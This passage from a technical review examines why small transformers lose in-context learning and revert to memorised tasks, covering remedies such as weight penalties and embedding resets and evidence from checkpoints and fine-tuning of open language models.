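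It is harder to tell whether capacity explains the thresholds in the regression experiments. The main model of Raventós and colleagues has twice as many layers as their small one and is twice as wide, so it has about eight times as many parameters. Its threshold is also about eight times as high, as one would expect if capacity set the threshold. However, making the main model even wider did not raise its threshold.

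Capacity explains less convincingly why the models of Carroll and colleagues stopped reverting somewhere above 256 tasks. A list of 256 tasks in eight dimensions contains 2,048 numbers, and their transformer has 2.65 million parameters, or about 1,300 for each number. Carroll and colleagues do not rule capacity out, since the network needs parameters to compute with the list as well as to store it. But across four architectures, the widest four times as wide as the narrowest, the threshold rose only slightly with size.

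A threshold that rises with model size would not prove that capacity is the cause. Wurgaft and colleagues found that transformers with wider feedforward blocks memorise more, and their formula accommodates this with a smaller penalty for complexity. With a smaller penalty, the model reverts to memorising earlier, even without a hard limit on capacity.

Carroll and colleagues raise the further possibility that networks lose the ability to change. In earlier work on a similar transformer, many weights shrank towards zero late in training, and the network's estimated complexity fell. In their own runs, complexity falls at a similar stage for every $T$. Reversion starts later as $T$ grows, and its start coincides with this decline at very roughly the number of tasks where reversion no longer occurs. A model that has not started to memorise by then may be unable to move away from ridge regression,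 even if it has enough capacity for dMMSE and would get a lower loss from it. Carroll and colleagues reach no firm conclusion, but this would explain why their models with 362 or more tasks never reverted, although models with fewer tasks had done so early in the run.

### Experiments that could decide between them

The most direct test would be to train networks of several sizes for longer, just below and just above the proposed limit. The runs need to be very close to the limit, because farther away a power law with a limit looks much like ordinary steep growth. From 3,500 to 6,000 chains, the formula of Gibson and colleagues predicts that the generalising period becomes 12 times as long, while growth as the fourth power of $T$ would make it 9 times as long. At 6,650 chains, the period would be 100 times as long as at 3,500 under the formula and 13 times as long under fourth-power growth,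 a difference that even a few noisy runs could be enough to detect.

One could train the original network and one with a deeper decoder on 8,000 chains, which is above the limit of 7,000. If the original network eventually memorised some of them, 7,000 would not be a true limit. If only the deeper network did, generalisation would be permanent in the original and temporary in the deeper one, though a finite run can never fully rule out that the original would memorise later. The learning rate would have to stay high enough for both networks to keep changing.

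To distinguish a lack of capacity from a loss of flexibility, experimenters could take a network that has already memorised a few thousand chains and gradually lengthen its list past 7,000. If it went back to generalising, that would support the explanation that its capacity is limited. If it kept memorising, the networks that generalise on lists of that length must also have enough capacity to memorise them, and something about their training prevents it.

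## What hastens, delays or prevents the reversion

When a model reverts depends on the number of training tasks, the shape of the task list, the network, the training settings and the prompts. The transformers that Turnbull and Simon trained on task lists without kurtosis, for example, kept generalising. Most of the evidence comes from regression and character labelling, and their results sometimes differ. In character labelling, memorising ends up only slightly better than copying, so a modest change may be enough to remove its advantage.

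### Model size

Larger models revert more in some experiments and less in others. In the table, embedding size means the length of the vector that represents each position inside the network.

| Experiment | What grew | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Panwar and colleagues, regression, 256 to 2,048 tasks | layers and embedding size | more reversion |
| Panwar and colleagues, regression, 16 to 128 tasks | layers and embedding size | no clear trend |
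| Wurgaft and colleagues, urns | width of the feedforward blocks | more memorising |
| Singh and colleagues (2023), characters | number of layers | no consistent effect |
| Singh and colleagues (2023), characters | embedding size | higher peak, gentler decline |

In the regression experiments, models of every size reverted. For short lists (16 to 64 tasks), there was no trend with model size, but this may only be because even the standard model ended up at dMMSE, leaving a larger model little room to go further.

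The trade-off explanation can account for these results if larger networks have a smaller complexity penalty. When Wurgaft and colleagues fitted their formula to the urn models, the exponent $\beta$ fell exponentially as the feedforward blocks got wider. But they estimated $\beta$ from the same models whose behaviour it describes, and the formula did not predict that it would fall. A wider network might also memorise more because it has more room for the list, or because it learns the list faster.

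The results of the character experiments are harder to explain by a smaller penalty. In-context learning lasted longer with a larger embedding, but not with a deeper network. The 18-layer model peaked lower than the 12-layer one, and accuracy declined at roughly the same rate at every depth. Singh and colleagues suspected that the circuits for copying and for memory compete for space in the vectors that pass between layers, and that longer vectors reduce this competition.

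Wider networks might shift to memorising more slowly simply because they are better at in-context learning. To test this, further models were trained on prompts that could be solved only by in-context learning or only by memorising (in-weights learning). Larger embeddings, which make the network wider, consistently improved in-weights learning but not in-context learning. Widening the network therefore slowed the shift even though it made memorising easier. If the shift depended only on how easily a network can memorise, widening should have sped it up. This is decent indirect evidence that the two strategies compete, although nobody measured the competition itself.

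The conflict with the regression results remains, because the larger regression models also had larger embeddings and reverted more. Widening one component at a time on both tasks would show whether the difference comes from the component or the task.

### Learning rate

Panwar and colleagues trained regression models on 128 tasks at several learning rates, with and without a schedule that changes the rate during training. All the models reverted, though how far depended on the settings, so the effect is not caused by one particular schedule.

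Lowering the learning rate over time brought some of the models that Wurgaft and colleagues trained closer to the memorising predictor. They note that this is bad for generalisation to new tasks in this setting, but they expect the ability to move on to more complex solutions to be useful in realistic training.

The same schedule can also preserve generalisation if the learning rate falls so low that the model stops changing before it reverts. Such a schedule would be hard to rely on, because its effect in regression depended on the length of the warm-up. The trade-off formula does not explain this dependence, because neither the loss nor the complexity of the two predictors depends on the warm-up.

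### Penalising large weights

L2 regularisation was the most reliable remedy Singh and colleagues found in 2023. It adds the sum of the squared weights, multiplied by a chosen strength, to the training loss. As they raised the strength, in-context learning declined more slowly, and at the best settings it did not decline before training ended. In-weights learning instead appeared and then faded. Above a strength of 0.0001, the penalty was too heavy, and in-context learning declined again without any gain in in-weights learning.

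They interpret this to mean that copying needs smaller weights than memory does. That is plausible, since one copying procedure works for all characters, whereas memory needs a separate association for each of 1,600. Suppose, with invented numbers, that memory has a prediction loss 0.001 lower than copying, but its squared weights sum to 200 more. If the penalty on squared weights has a strength of 0.00001, the extra weights add 0.002 to the total loss, so copying has the lower total. At a tenth of that strength, they add only 0.0002, so memory does.

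This also shows why a penalty could stop the reversion instead of just delaying it. In the free-energy formula, complexity counts for less as data accumulate, but an L2 penalty is part of the loss at every step, so it keeps its full weight however long training lasts.

With the penalty, the model loses most of its in-weights learning. The training loss also levels off at a higher value, but the loss that Singh and colleagues plot includes the penalty, so readers cannot tell from it how much worse the predictions are. Regression would be a harder test because the penalty would have to outweigh the full loss advantage of dMMSE, and a penalty that strong might also damage ridge regression.

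The penalty's effect depends on which weights it covers. When it covered only the attention layers, in-context learning still declined. When it covered only the feedforward blocks, or only the network that processes the images, the decline was much weaker. Earlier research had located stored associations in feedforward blocks, so a penalty there should weaken memory most. Conversely, in Nguyen and Reddy's one-layer transformer, copying faded only if the attention layer had the heavier penalty. These results support the view that the two strategies rely on different parts of the network, at least in networks with feedforward blocks. In the attention-only network from 2025, both strategies use the same kind of layer, so a penalty could not target memory in this way.

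### The dimension of the problem

Panwar and colleagues also trained regression models on 128 tasks in 3, 8 and 16 dimensions, adjusting the noise to keep the signal-to-noise ratio constant. They measured forgetting as the gap between the model's final loss on new tasks and that of ridge regression, and report that this gap grew in proportion to the dimension.

Part of this growth arises because the same degree of reversion does more harm in higher dimensions. In three dimensions, 128 random task vectors cover the space fairly well, so the squared distance from a new task of typical length to the nearest training task is roughly a tenth of the new task's squared length. That fraction rises to about half in eight dimensions and four fifths in sixteen, where the nearest training task is hardly a better guess than the zero vector. A model that moves halfway to dMMSE therefore loses little in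 three dimensions and a great deal in sixteen.

There are also reasons to expect more reversion in higher dimensions. Ridge regression needs at least as many examples as there are dimensions, so recognising a training task from a few examples becomes more valuable as the dimension grows. A list of fixed length also resembles a normal distribution less closely, because many more entries of skewness and kurtosis can differ from zero by chance. The trade-off explanation and Turnbull and Simon's theory therefore make the same prediction, so the experiment does not favour either.

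### How often each class recurs

Singh and colleagues separately tested two ways of enlarging the training set for character labelling. Adding more characters made in-context learning peak higher and decline more slowly. Increasing the number of drawings of each character from 10 to 15 and then to 20 also raised the peak but made the decline steeper.

They then held the total at 256,000 images, training one model on 12,800 characters with 20 drawings each and the other on 1,600 characters with 160 drawings each. In-context learning was stronger and lasted better with 12,800 characters, so the total number of images does not by itself determine how long it lasts. Singh and colleagues suggest that the important difference is how often each character comes up, which was one-eighth as often in the 12,800-character set. However, that model also had eight times as many labels to memorise, so the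 experiment cannot separate the effect of repetition from that of the number of labels.

Changing the frequencies of a fixed set of characters is a cleaner test. Singh and colleagues made the frequency of the character at rank $r$ proportional to $1/r^{a}$. Word frequencies in natural language roughly follow this pattern, known as Zipf's law. With 1,600 characters and $a=1$, the most common character makes up about 13% of draws, and the rarest appears an eighth as often as it would if all were equally common. In-context learning then peaked much later and declined slowly. The number of labels to memorise had not changed, so this result favours explanations in which memory of an item improves with each sighting. It fits less naturally with a formula that measures complexity by the length of the list, although changing the frequencies also changes the value of memorising each entry.

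Too much skew, however, prevented in-context learning, which never appeared with $a=2$. At that setting, the ten most common characters account for about 94% of draws, and the model could presumably memorise them so quickly that there was little error left for copying to reduce.

Moderate skew also let the two strategies coexist for a time, with more in-weights learning than in the model trained on equal frequencies, but in-context learning still declined eventually. In 2023, Singh and colleagues knew of no effective way to keep both strategies except stopping training at the right moment.

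### Making the match exact

Two years later, Singh and colleagues used their four-vector model to look for training data on which in-context learning would last. In that model, in-context learning persists when memory has no final advantage ($\mu=0$). This suggested two conditions for a strategy to last: it is learned faster than its rival, and it ends up at least as accurate.

In-context learning already met the first condition on the usual prompts. To meet the second, the experiment used the prompts in which the query is identical to one of the labelled images. Copying became easier, but memorising did not, because there were still 20 drawings per character.

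The small two-layer model then learned to follow the prompt every time on test prompts with swapped labels, and it kept doing so. Singh and colleagues repeated the experiment with the 12-layer model from 2023, making all three relevant images in the prompt identical to the query, and saw no sign of a decline in in-context learning. This result is less conclusive because in-context learning had only partly faded in the comparison run with different drawings.

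The change does not reduce accuracy on the training prompts. However, exact matching is now enough, so training no longer rewards recognising a character across different drawings. Practitioners could also rarely arrange for a prompt to contain an exact copy of the question followed by its answer.

The result agrees with both the trade-off and the circuit explanations, in which memorisation eventually wins because it has the lower loss. The idea that the faster strategy persists when the final losses are equal comes only from the circuit explanation. Regression has no exact equivalent of this equal-loss case, because dMMSE needs fewer examples than ridge regression however clean the data are. The closest equivalent is a very long prompt, such as the 96-example prompts Turnbull and Simon used.

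### Growing and looping the network

Some remedies change how the network gets its depth. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* compares an ordinary 12-layer transformer with two alternatives, one grown and one looped, on characters with fixed labels. The grown network starts with four layers. The experimenters copy its middle four at step 50,000 and again at step 100,000, and all 12 layers then train independently. The looped network has four layers and applies them three times in a row.

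Over 40 million steps, with four random seeds for each design, the grown and looped networks kept more of their in-context learning than the ordinary one. Their in-context learning still declined gradually, so these designs delay the reversion but do not prevent it. Both ended with lower in-weights accuracy than the ordinary network, and the looped network's was the lowest.

The looped network has a third as many separate layers for storing labels, so limited capacity could explain its behaviour. Capacity cannot explain the behaviour of the grown network, which had 12 independent layers for all but the first 100,000 steps (0.25% of the run) yet kept behaving much like a network that had four layers throughout training. Events very early in training evidently had lasting effects, which fits the circuit explanation better than a formula containing only the losses and complexities of the final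 predictors.

The comparison with the four-layer network also weakens the case for growing as a remedy, because a network that is shallow from the start apparently gives the same benefit. It also fits poorly with the 2023 result that depth has no consistent effect. The same paper covers language models with up to 3 billion parameters, but for those it measures how well they use context, not whether they revert.

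### Resetting the embeddings

Anand, Lepori and colleagues (2024), in *Dual Process Learning*, tried to keep both strategies by repeatedly erasing part of the model's memory. A language model represents each token (a word or word fragment) by an embedding, a vector it learns during training. The embedding is one place where the model can store information about the token.

Anand and colleagues' toy task uses 10,000 made-up nouns and adjectives in short sentences like "dog is happy" or "is happy dog". The model must work out whether a given word is the noun or the adjective, then output the words in a matching order. It can tell from the sentence, because the adjective always follows "is", or it can memorise each word's type. To test whether the model can handle words it has never seen, they replaced the learned embeddings with random vectors.

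With ordinary training, accuracy on such unseen words rose early and then collapsed. This loss is narrower than the reversion in regression, because in most runs the models still used the sentence to some extent for familiar words and failed only when the embedding was unfamiliar. L2 regularisation did not solve the problem, and raising weight decay, a related setting, from 0.01 to 0.1 made little or no difference.

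Anand and colleagues compared two schedules for resetting the whole table of embeddings to random values:

- **Resets throughout training**, every 1,000 steps, gave nearly perfect accuracy on unseen words. But the model could no longer store anything lasting in its embeddings, and its performance dropped after each reset.
- **Resets only during an initial period** let the model memorise common words afterwards while it continued to use the sentence for rare and unseen ones. If the initial period was too short, this worked only some of the time.

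The second schedule is the only remedy here meant to preserve in-weights learning as well as in-context learning. In a version of the character task that used learned tokens instead of images, a four-layer model whose resets ended after 8,000 steps could still handle unseen tokens and kept about 90% of its in-weights learning on common ones. But Anand and colleagues had to search for suitable settings, and it is unclear whether the benefit would last through the tens of millions of steps over which in-context learning fades in the character experiments.

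The method also depends on where a model stores what it has memorised. A regression transformer receives numbers, not tokens from a vocabulary, so it must store its task vectors in other weights. Resetting those weights might erase the circuit for generalising along with the task vectors.

The experiments on regularisation and exact matching, and the character experiments with grown and looped networks, all used small models on artificial tasks. Anand and colleagues also applied a variant of their method to GPT-2 large, a language model that OpenAI had already trained on ordinary text. They trained it for another 2,000 steps on Wikipedia articles, replacing about 10% of the tokens at each step with random embeddings and restoring the original embeddings afterwards.

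Anand and colleagues tested the resets on syllogisms of the form "All X are Y. All Y are Z. Therefore, all X are", comparing the probabilities the model gave to Z and Y. When X was an unseen token, accuracy rose from 2% to 92.7%, whereas ordinary training on the same articles left it well below the chance level of 50%. With familiar letters in all three places, accuracy fell only slightly, from 93.3% to 92.3%. However, the test covers only one form of argument, and the method repairs a finished model instead of preventing the loss. They call it a proof of concept and leave open whether resets would work in the original training of a large language model.

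## Whether large language models show the reversion

Researchers have shown the reversion in small transformers trained on artificial tasks. It is still an open question whether it also happens while a large language model trains on ordinary text. At least three studies have tracked in-context learning across checkpoints of such models (versions saved during training), and none found that the ability rose and then faded permanently. The closest match occurs during fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a trained model to a purpose, when language models rely on their prompts more at first and then less.

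Nobody can write down the two predictors for a language model, because nobody has a list of its training tasks. The nearest equivalent of memorising is mistaking a new task for a familiar one. Suppose the examples in a prompt label favourable film reviews "negative" and unfavourable ones "positive". A model that works out the task from the examples will follow the swapped labels, whereas one that has reverted will treat the task as ordinary sentiment classification, much as dMMSE converges on the nearest training task.

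### Reasons to expect it

Singh and colleagues raised the concern in 2023 that large language models might show the reversion. Developers often train small models on far more text than would be optimal for the computing budget, sometimes repeating text, because small models are cheaper to run. This practice relies on the assumption that an ability, once it has emerged, will last as long as the training loss keeps falling. The character experiments showed that an ability can disappear while the loss is still falling.

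Long training matters because, in Chan and colleagues' theory, memory overtakes copying once a model has seen an item often enough (roughly 200 times with their illustrative settings). Nobody knows the figure for a language model. If it were also about 200, memory would overtake copying after about 200 billion words for an item that occurs once in a billion words. Current models train on trillions of words.

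Training on ordinary text also directly encourages a model to use memory. Chan and colleagues point out that the start of a document has no useful context, so a model can predict well there only from what its weights store. They add that if a network treats similar inputs alike, this reliance on memory could spread to text where the context would have been enough. In the main character experiment, by contrast, every training prompt contained the answer.

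### Reasons to doubt it

Web text contains a vast number of tasks, and many of its items are rare. If an item's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank, ten times as much text contains ten times as many items that appear at least a given number of times. But new names, terms and topics keep appearing, and for those the prompt is still more useful than what the model has memorised. In the character experiments with skewed frequencies, in-context learning lasted longer but still declined. Those experiments used only 1,600 characters, though, and never added new ones.

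Some of what a model reads is also useless to store. The name of a variable in a program or the name of a minor figure in a story often has meaning only within that document. This resembles the character experiments that reassigned the labels in every prompt, where in-context learning did not fade.

Language models also differ from the regression transformer of Carroll and colleagues in capacity. That transformer had about 1,300 parameters for every number in a list of 256 tasks. The open model OLMo3-32B has 32 billion parameters and had been trained on 4.9 trillion tokens, about 150 per parameter, by one of the checkpoints tested in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2026). A language model therefore can't store most of its training data, although it would only need to store what recurs.

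These arguments make a complete reversion unlikely, but a partial one is still possible. If the change happens item by item, as in Chan and colleagues' theory, a test that averages over common and rare material could miss it.

### What checkpoints of open models show

In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) tested seven models from Pythia, a family of open language models with published checkpoints. The models had 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and each was tested at eight points in training. They measured accuracy on 19 language tasks with ten examples in the prompt. In every model, accuracy began to rise at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and kept rising gradually until the end of training.

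The strength of induction heads, by contrast, rose sharply at around step 1,000, then levelled off or fell slightly. Yin and Steinhardt found that few-shot accuracy depends mainly on other components, called function vector heads, whose output encodes the task that the examples demonstrate. A dip in induction head strength therefore does not by itself indicate a reversion. Function vector heads kept getting stronger from about step 16,000 onwards, and many of them had started out as induction heads. In models with over a billion parameters, switching off induction heads that were not also strong function vector heads did about as little harm as switching off random heads.

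This is good evidence against a general loss of few-shot ability in Pythia, but weaker evidence against reversion. Many of the tasks, such as giving a word's opposite or translating it, appear in a language model's training text. A memorising predictor also uses examples to recognise a familiar task, so its accuracy on such tasks would rise too. In the regression experiments, the training-task loss kept improving throughout the reversion.

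*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) reports that in OLMo-2, another open family, models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters could already copy a label that occurs twice in the prompt at the first checkpoint, and could still do so later. When each label occurs only once, the model has to use the item's class to find the right one. The smaller model never managed this. The larger one did by 630 billion tokens, with an accuracy of 67% and an average margin of 0.86 in favour of the right label. At 3.9 trillion tokens the margin was 0.72. We can conclude very little from this slight decline, because each figure comes from only 30 prompts. At that sample size, an accuracy of 67% has a standard error of about 9 percentage points.

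Wen and colleagues tested this more directly. They followed OLMo3 models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, and Apertus models with 8 billion and 70 billion, through pre-training, the main stage of training on general text. The models were trained on between 9 and 90 times as much text as recommended for their size under a standard rule. In one test, the researchers swapped the labels in eight datasets for classifying sentiment or topic, with 24 to 100 examples in each prompt.

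The models switched back and forth between the swapped labels and the usual ones, rather than following the swapped labels for a while and then stopping for good. Wen and colleagues call this "mode-hopping". On film reviews, the smaller models consistently gave the usual label, while the larger ones often followed the prompt. Accuracy was stable with the correct labels, so the models were not erratic in general.

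The largest swing came from a different test, in which the answers to a series of simple additions and subtractions run 1, 2, 3 and so on until the last question breaks the pattern. OLMo3-32B got 81% of these last questions right after 2.17 trillion tokens, none after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. However, the wrong answer continues the pattern in the prompt and the right one requires arithmetic that the model learned in training, so this test does not set the prompt against memory. The swapped labels are the better comparison with the small-model experiments.

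Wen and colleagues ruled out several simple causes. The swings also appeared in the probabilities the models gave to each answer, so they were not an artefact of scoring answers as right or wrong. One further training step barely changed the model's behaviour, and averaging the weights of five checkpoints reduced the swings without removing them. Wen and colleagues suspect that general and shallow circuits compete for limited capacity, and that the text in each stretch of training determines which circuits dominate. In a small follow-up on the same arithmetic test, they continued training OLMo3-32B on text selected to favour one behaviour or the other, and the model showed the chosen behaviour more consistently.

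If they are right, the competition resembles the one in small transformers. But the small models lost their in-context learning gradually and mostly did not regain it, while OLMo3-32B recovered within tens of billions of tokens, a small fraction of its training. Wen and colleagues also conclude that models generalise more often as they get larger and are trained on more text, which is the opposite of what a reversion would produce. Their results still undermine the assumption that a falling loss guarantees stable use of the prompt. They also show that comparing two checkpoints could easily mislead, since one might be at a peak and the other at a trough.

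The same caution applies to Wen and colleagues' finding that a checkpoint at 4.5 trillion tokens was a better starting point for further training than one at 4.9 trillion. After additional training on mathematics, the earlier checkpoint scored 36.3% on a set of hard science questions and the later one 29.8%. But they had picked these two checkpoints because one did well on their tests and the other badly, so the gap is not evidence of a steady decline.

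Reversion is easy to confuse with what Springer and colleagues (2025) call "catastrophic overtraining", in which models become harder to fine-tune after very long pre-training. Such a model could still learn well from examples in its prompt.

### The effect of repeated text

If memorising displaces in-context learning, repeating the training text should weaken in-context learning further. *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (2022) provides some support for this from small language models. One test used two-layer transformers trained on data that was half repeated text. The prompt contained the first paragraph of *Harry Potter* up to 11 times in a row. A model that can copy from its prompt should predict the later copies easily.

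Some of these models were much worse at copying and gained less from their context. The damage was severe at the peak of a double-descent curve, on which test error falls, rises and then falls again. Repetition can therefore harm a model's ability to use a prompt, but the harm does not necessarily keep growing as training continues.

These models could also memorise the repeated passages, whereas the regression models could memorise only tasks. Removing duplicate documents from a language model's training text would eliminate repeated passages but leave recurring tasks and facts.

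### A rise and fall during instruction tuning

Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024), in *Context-Parametric Inversion*, found a full rise and fall in reliance on the prompt in language models with about 7 billion parameters. They studied instruction tuning, which trains a model on instructions paired with good responses, and tested whether the model answers from its prompt when the prompt contradicts what it learned in pre-training. The tests included altered biographies of 500 real people, 400 questions about fictional world events, and sayings to be completed with an unusual ending, such as "heavy" after "Absence makes the heart grow".

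Across these tests, Llama2-7B followed the prompt about 30% of the time before instruction tuning. The rate rose to about 60% early in tuning and then fell to around 35%, while scores on standard benchmarks kept improving. The same pattern appeared in Pythia-6.9B and Mistral-7B and with three different instruction datasets. On the sayings, the peak came well before the end of the first pass through the data, so repeated training on the same examples did not cause it.

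Goyal and colleagues then changed the training data to find the cause. The table shows the results for Llama2-7B and the Alpaca instruction dataset.

| Training data | Use of the prompt |
|---|---|
| All examples | rises, then falls |
| Without the 5% that mention countries or capitals, tested on capitals | rises, then falls |
| Only the 30% or so that come with a context | rises, then falls |
| Without the quarter that are easiest to answer if one hides the context | rises, then barely falls |

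The decline came mainly from examples whose context repeats something the model already knows, such as a question about Lionel Messi's country accompanied by an account of Messi's career. The model can answer these from either the context or its memory. Removing facts that contradicted the test prompts made little difference, so the model was not simply memorising those facts. A shortage of examples with a context did not fully explain the decline either.

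Their explanation is that different examples drive learning at different stages. An example's influence on the weights is roughly proportional to the probability that the model still gives to wrong answers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model at first gives the right answer a probability of 0.1 on examples that require the context and 0.7 on examples it could answer from memory. Wrong answers then get 0.9 and 0.3, so the examples that require the context dominate and the model learns to read it. Later the right answers might get 0.99 and 0.9, which leaves 0.01 and 0.1 for wrong answers, so the examples that memory can answer dominate. Goyal and colleagues prove a version of this for a one-layer transformer, in which attention moves first towards the context and then back towards the subject of the question.

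These results clearly parallel the character experiments, where both strategies also solved the training prompts and the model moved from one to the other. But the language models had stored most of the relevant facts before instruction tuning began, and tuning mainly changed how much they relied on those facts. The tests also measure whether a model accepts a statement in its prompt, which is easier than learning a new task from examples. The results are the best evidence that something like the reversion can happen in a large model, but they do not show that models lose in-context learning during pre-training.

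### Fine-tuning on facts and on single tasks

Chan and colleagues tested directly whether memorising facts weakens a language model's use of its prompt. They fine-tuned Gemini Nano 1, a Google model with 1.8 billion parameters, on eight questions about where a person lives. Four questions used real names for the person and city, and four used invented names. The model learned all four real pairs and two of the invented ones.

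They then put a contradictory statement before each question, for example that Kaitlyn lives in the imaginary city of Kjheergg. The original model answered "Kjheergg" all eight times. After fine-tuning, the most probable answer was the prompt's city in four cases, the memorised city in two, and a garbled version of the prompt's city in the other two.

Memorising can therefore override the prompt in a real language model, as the theory predicts. The garbled answers suggest fine-tuning also damaged the model's ability to copy an unfamiliar word, which is a different problem. When the prompt named Toronto instead, the model almost always followed it. The experiment compares only the start and end of fine-tuning on eight facts, so it cannot show a rise and fall.

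Developers more often fine-tune a model so that it can do a task without any examples. Lee, Sohn and Lee (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting In-Context Learning*, analysed what this does to a single layer of linear attention. The model first learns linear regression from examples in the prompt. Fine-tuning then trains it on one target task $w_0$ with no examples. If every weight can change, one optimal solution predicts

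$$\hat y=\frac{1}{k+1}\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{k+1}w_0^\top x_j+\frac1c\sum_{j=1}^{k}y_j\Big),$$

where $x_{k+1}$ is the input in question and $c$ is any positive constant. With no examples, this is the correct answer, $w_0^\top x_1$. With many examples, the model averages over all the inputs and outputs in the prompt, and the average shrinks to zero. Examples thus ruin its answers even on the task it has just learned.

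The remedy is to train only the value matrix, which determines what information attention passes on, and to freeze the part of attention that compares inputs. The table gives the resulting errors in five dimensions, excluding unavoidable noise. Always guessing zero gives an error of 1.

| Model | Target task, no examples | Target task, many examples | Opposite task $-w_0$, many examples |
|---|---|---|---|
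| Before fine-tuning | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| All weights fine-tuned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Only the value matrix fine-tuned | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Lee and colleagues saw the same tendency in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a language model with 3 billion parameters. Fine-tuning all its weights on humanities questions raised its accuracy without examples in the prompt but lowered its accuracy with seven examples. Training only the value matrices raised accuracy without examples by a similar amount and preserved the benefit of examples. The loss from full fine-tuning has a simpler cause than the reversion, because the fine-tuning prompts contained no examples and so training did not reward the model for using them.

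The damage is not always large. He and Hu (2026), in *Attention Sensitivity Is Not Enough*, gave Llama-2-7B classification tasks with arbitrary labels, which it could solve only by reading the examples. Its accuracy was 66.9% with correctly labelled examples and 36.3% with swapped labels, a gap of 30.6 points. After 5,000 steps of ordinary instruction tuning, the gap was 18.8 points. The confidence intervals overlap, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but the model clearly still used its examples.

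In their main experiment, they trained another copy of the model to make its attention change as much as possible when the examples changed. Its attention became almost as sensitive as mathematically possible, but on a harder set of questions the model did no better with correct examples than with mismatched ones. As with induction heads in Pythia, measuring attention cannot replace testing the model's answers.

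The content of the fine-tuning data seems to matter a good deal. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *On the Loss of Context Awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning*, also found that instruction tuning can weaken a model's ability to use information from the user. They report that instructions that depend on this information are rare in three common datasets, and suspect that models learn to give the user's text too little weight. By contrast, *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) keeps examples in the prompt during fine-tuning. On a navigation task with "yes" and "no" swapped, this worked much better than giving examples to a model without fine-tuning.

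Fine-tuning may also suppress in-context learning without erasing it. *TuCo* (2025) describes earlier work in which translating a prompt into a language with little training data restored a fine-tuned model's in-context learning. Presumably the older behaviour survived in that language because the fine-tuning data contained little of it. The regression models similarly regained part of their ability on new tasks without retraining.

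### An experiment that could settle it

To look for the reversion in pre-training, researchers would need to know which tasks the model had seen. They could invent codes, each with its own rule for assigning made-up labels to common nouns, and plant a fixed list of them in ordinary training text. Each planted code would recur in thousands of documents, with different nouns each time. The planted codes would serve as the training tasks, and codes kept out of the text would serve as the new tasks.

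If a model reverted, its accuracy on new codes would rise and then fall, while its accuracy on the planted codes kept improving. Its mistakes on new codes would increasingly match the answers of the most similar planted code. If accuracy fell on both kinds of code, or the mistakes didn't match the answers of any planted code, the cause would be more general damage.

The number of planted codes and how often each recurs should vary between runs, with the total amount of text held constant. Based on the small-model results, accuracy on new codes should fall earlier with a short list and later with a long one. A control run would use a new code in every document, leaving nothing to memorise. If accuracy on new codes fell in that run too, the planted list could not be the cause.

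The measurements would have to be much more precise than in the OLMo-2 study. With 1,000 prompts, the standard error of an accuracy near 67% is about 1.5 percentage points. Researchers would also need many closely spaced checkpoints, because swings like those in OLMo3 could hide a slow decline or be mistaken for one. Continuing to train an existing open model would take less compute than starting from scratch, provided the learning rate stayed high enough for the model to change. Such a run could show that a large model can revert, but a failure to revert might only mean that the planted codes were too rare or the training too short.

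## What the reversion means for relying on in-context learning

Until someone runs such an experiment, developers of language models have to choose tests and decide when to stop training without knowing whether their models could revert. The small-model results can still guide them by showing which common tests would miss a reversion and what drawbacks preventing one would have.

### Testing on tasks the model has never seen

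As a small transformer reverts, its loss on the training tasks keeps falling, so developers cannot detect the reversion by watching that loss. Singh and colleagues warn that in-context learning fades so gradually that developers might not notice, and recommend tracking suitable validation measures throughout training.

A training loss below the generalising predictor's is a sure sign of memorising, and Gibson and colleagues used it as a test. But a model can be well on its way to memorising while unrelated errors keep its loss above that level. Nobody knows what that level is for a language model.

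The alternative is to hold out whole tasks, which must differ from the training tasks in whatever the model could memorise. In regression, that means new weight vectors. Panwar and colleagues trained on a list of function families, with a new function in every prompt. A model that had memorised the families would still have passed a test on new functions, so they tested on families outside the list.

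It also helps to hold out many tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues used 500 prompts, each from a different unseen task. Using 500 prompts from a single new task would be riskier, because that task might be close to a training task. For example, with training tasks at $-1$ and $+1$, dMMSE ends up wrong by 0.6 on a new task at 0.4, but by only 0.1 on one at 0.9.

Testing only the finished model would show poor performance on new tasks but not whether the model had ever done better. A few evenly spaced checkpoints may not be enough. In Carroll and colleagues' regression runs, saving a checkpoint every 10,000 steps would have missed the peaks of the models with 16 and 64 training tasks. Carroll and colleagues combined evenly spaced checkpoints with logarithmically spaced ones, which are dense at the start and increasingly far apart later. The swings in OLMo3's behaviour are a separate reason to test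 many checkpoints of language models.

### Placing a model between the two predictors

If both predictors have formulas, one can also measure how far a model has reverted, using the score with which Wurgaft and colleagues compared their three tasks. They call it relative distance, and it runs from 0 for the generalising predictor to 1 for the memorising one. Suppose the model is 0.3 from the generalising predictor and 0.1 from the memorising one, and the two predictors are 0.4 apart. Then the score is

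$$\frac12\left(1+\frac{0.3-0.1}{0.4}\right)=0.75,$$

so the model is three quarters of the way from generalising to memorising.

This reading assumes that the model lies on a straight line between the two predictors. A model at distances 0.5 and 0.3 would also score 0.75, although it is further from both. With ordinary distances, this assumption is easy to check, because the two distances add up to the gap between the predictors when the model is on the line. They add up to 0.4 in the first case, which equals the gap, and to 0.8 in the second.

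The problem can be severe early in training. On a prompt with one noiseless example from the training task $w=1$, dMMSE estimates about 1.0 and ridge regression 0.8. A model that has learned nothing and always answers 0 is 0.8 from ridge regression and 1.0 from dMMSE. The two predictors are 0.2 apart, so the model scores 0, the same as one that matches ridge regression exactly. With squared distances the score would be $-4$, but Wurgaft and colleagues clip scores to the range from 0 to 1, so the model would again score 0. They mention a regression model that always predicts the average as a case where the straight-line assumption fails. Anyone using the score should therefore report the two distances alongside it.

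The score is also more reliable on new tasks. After ten examples from the training task $w=1$, the two predictors differ by only about 0.02, so an unrelated error of 0.01 in the model's answer can shift the score by about 0.4. After ten examples from a new task at 0.4, they differ by about 0.6, and the same error shifts the score by less than 0.02.

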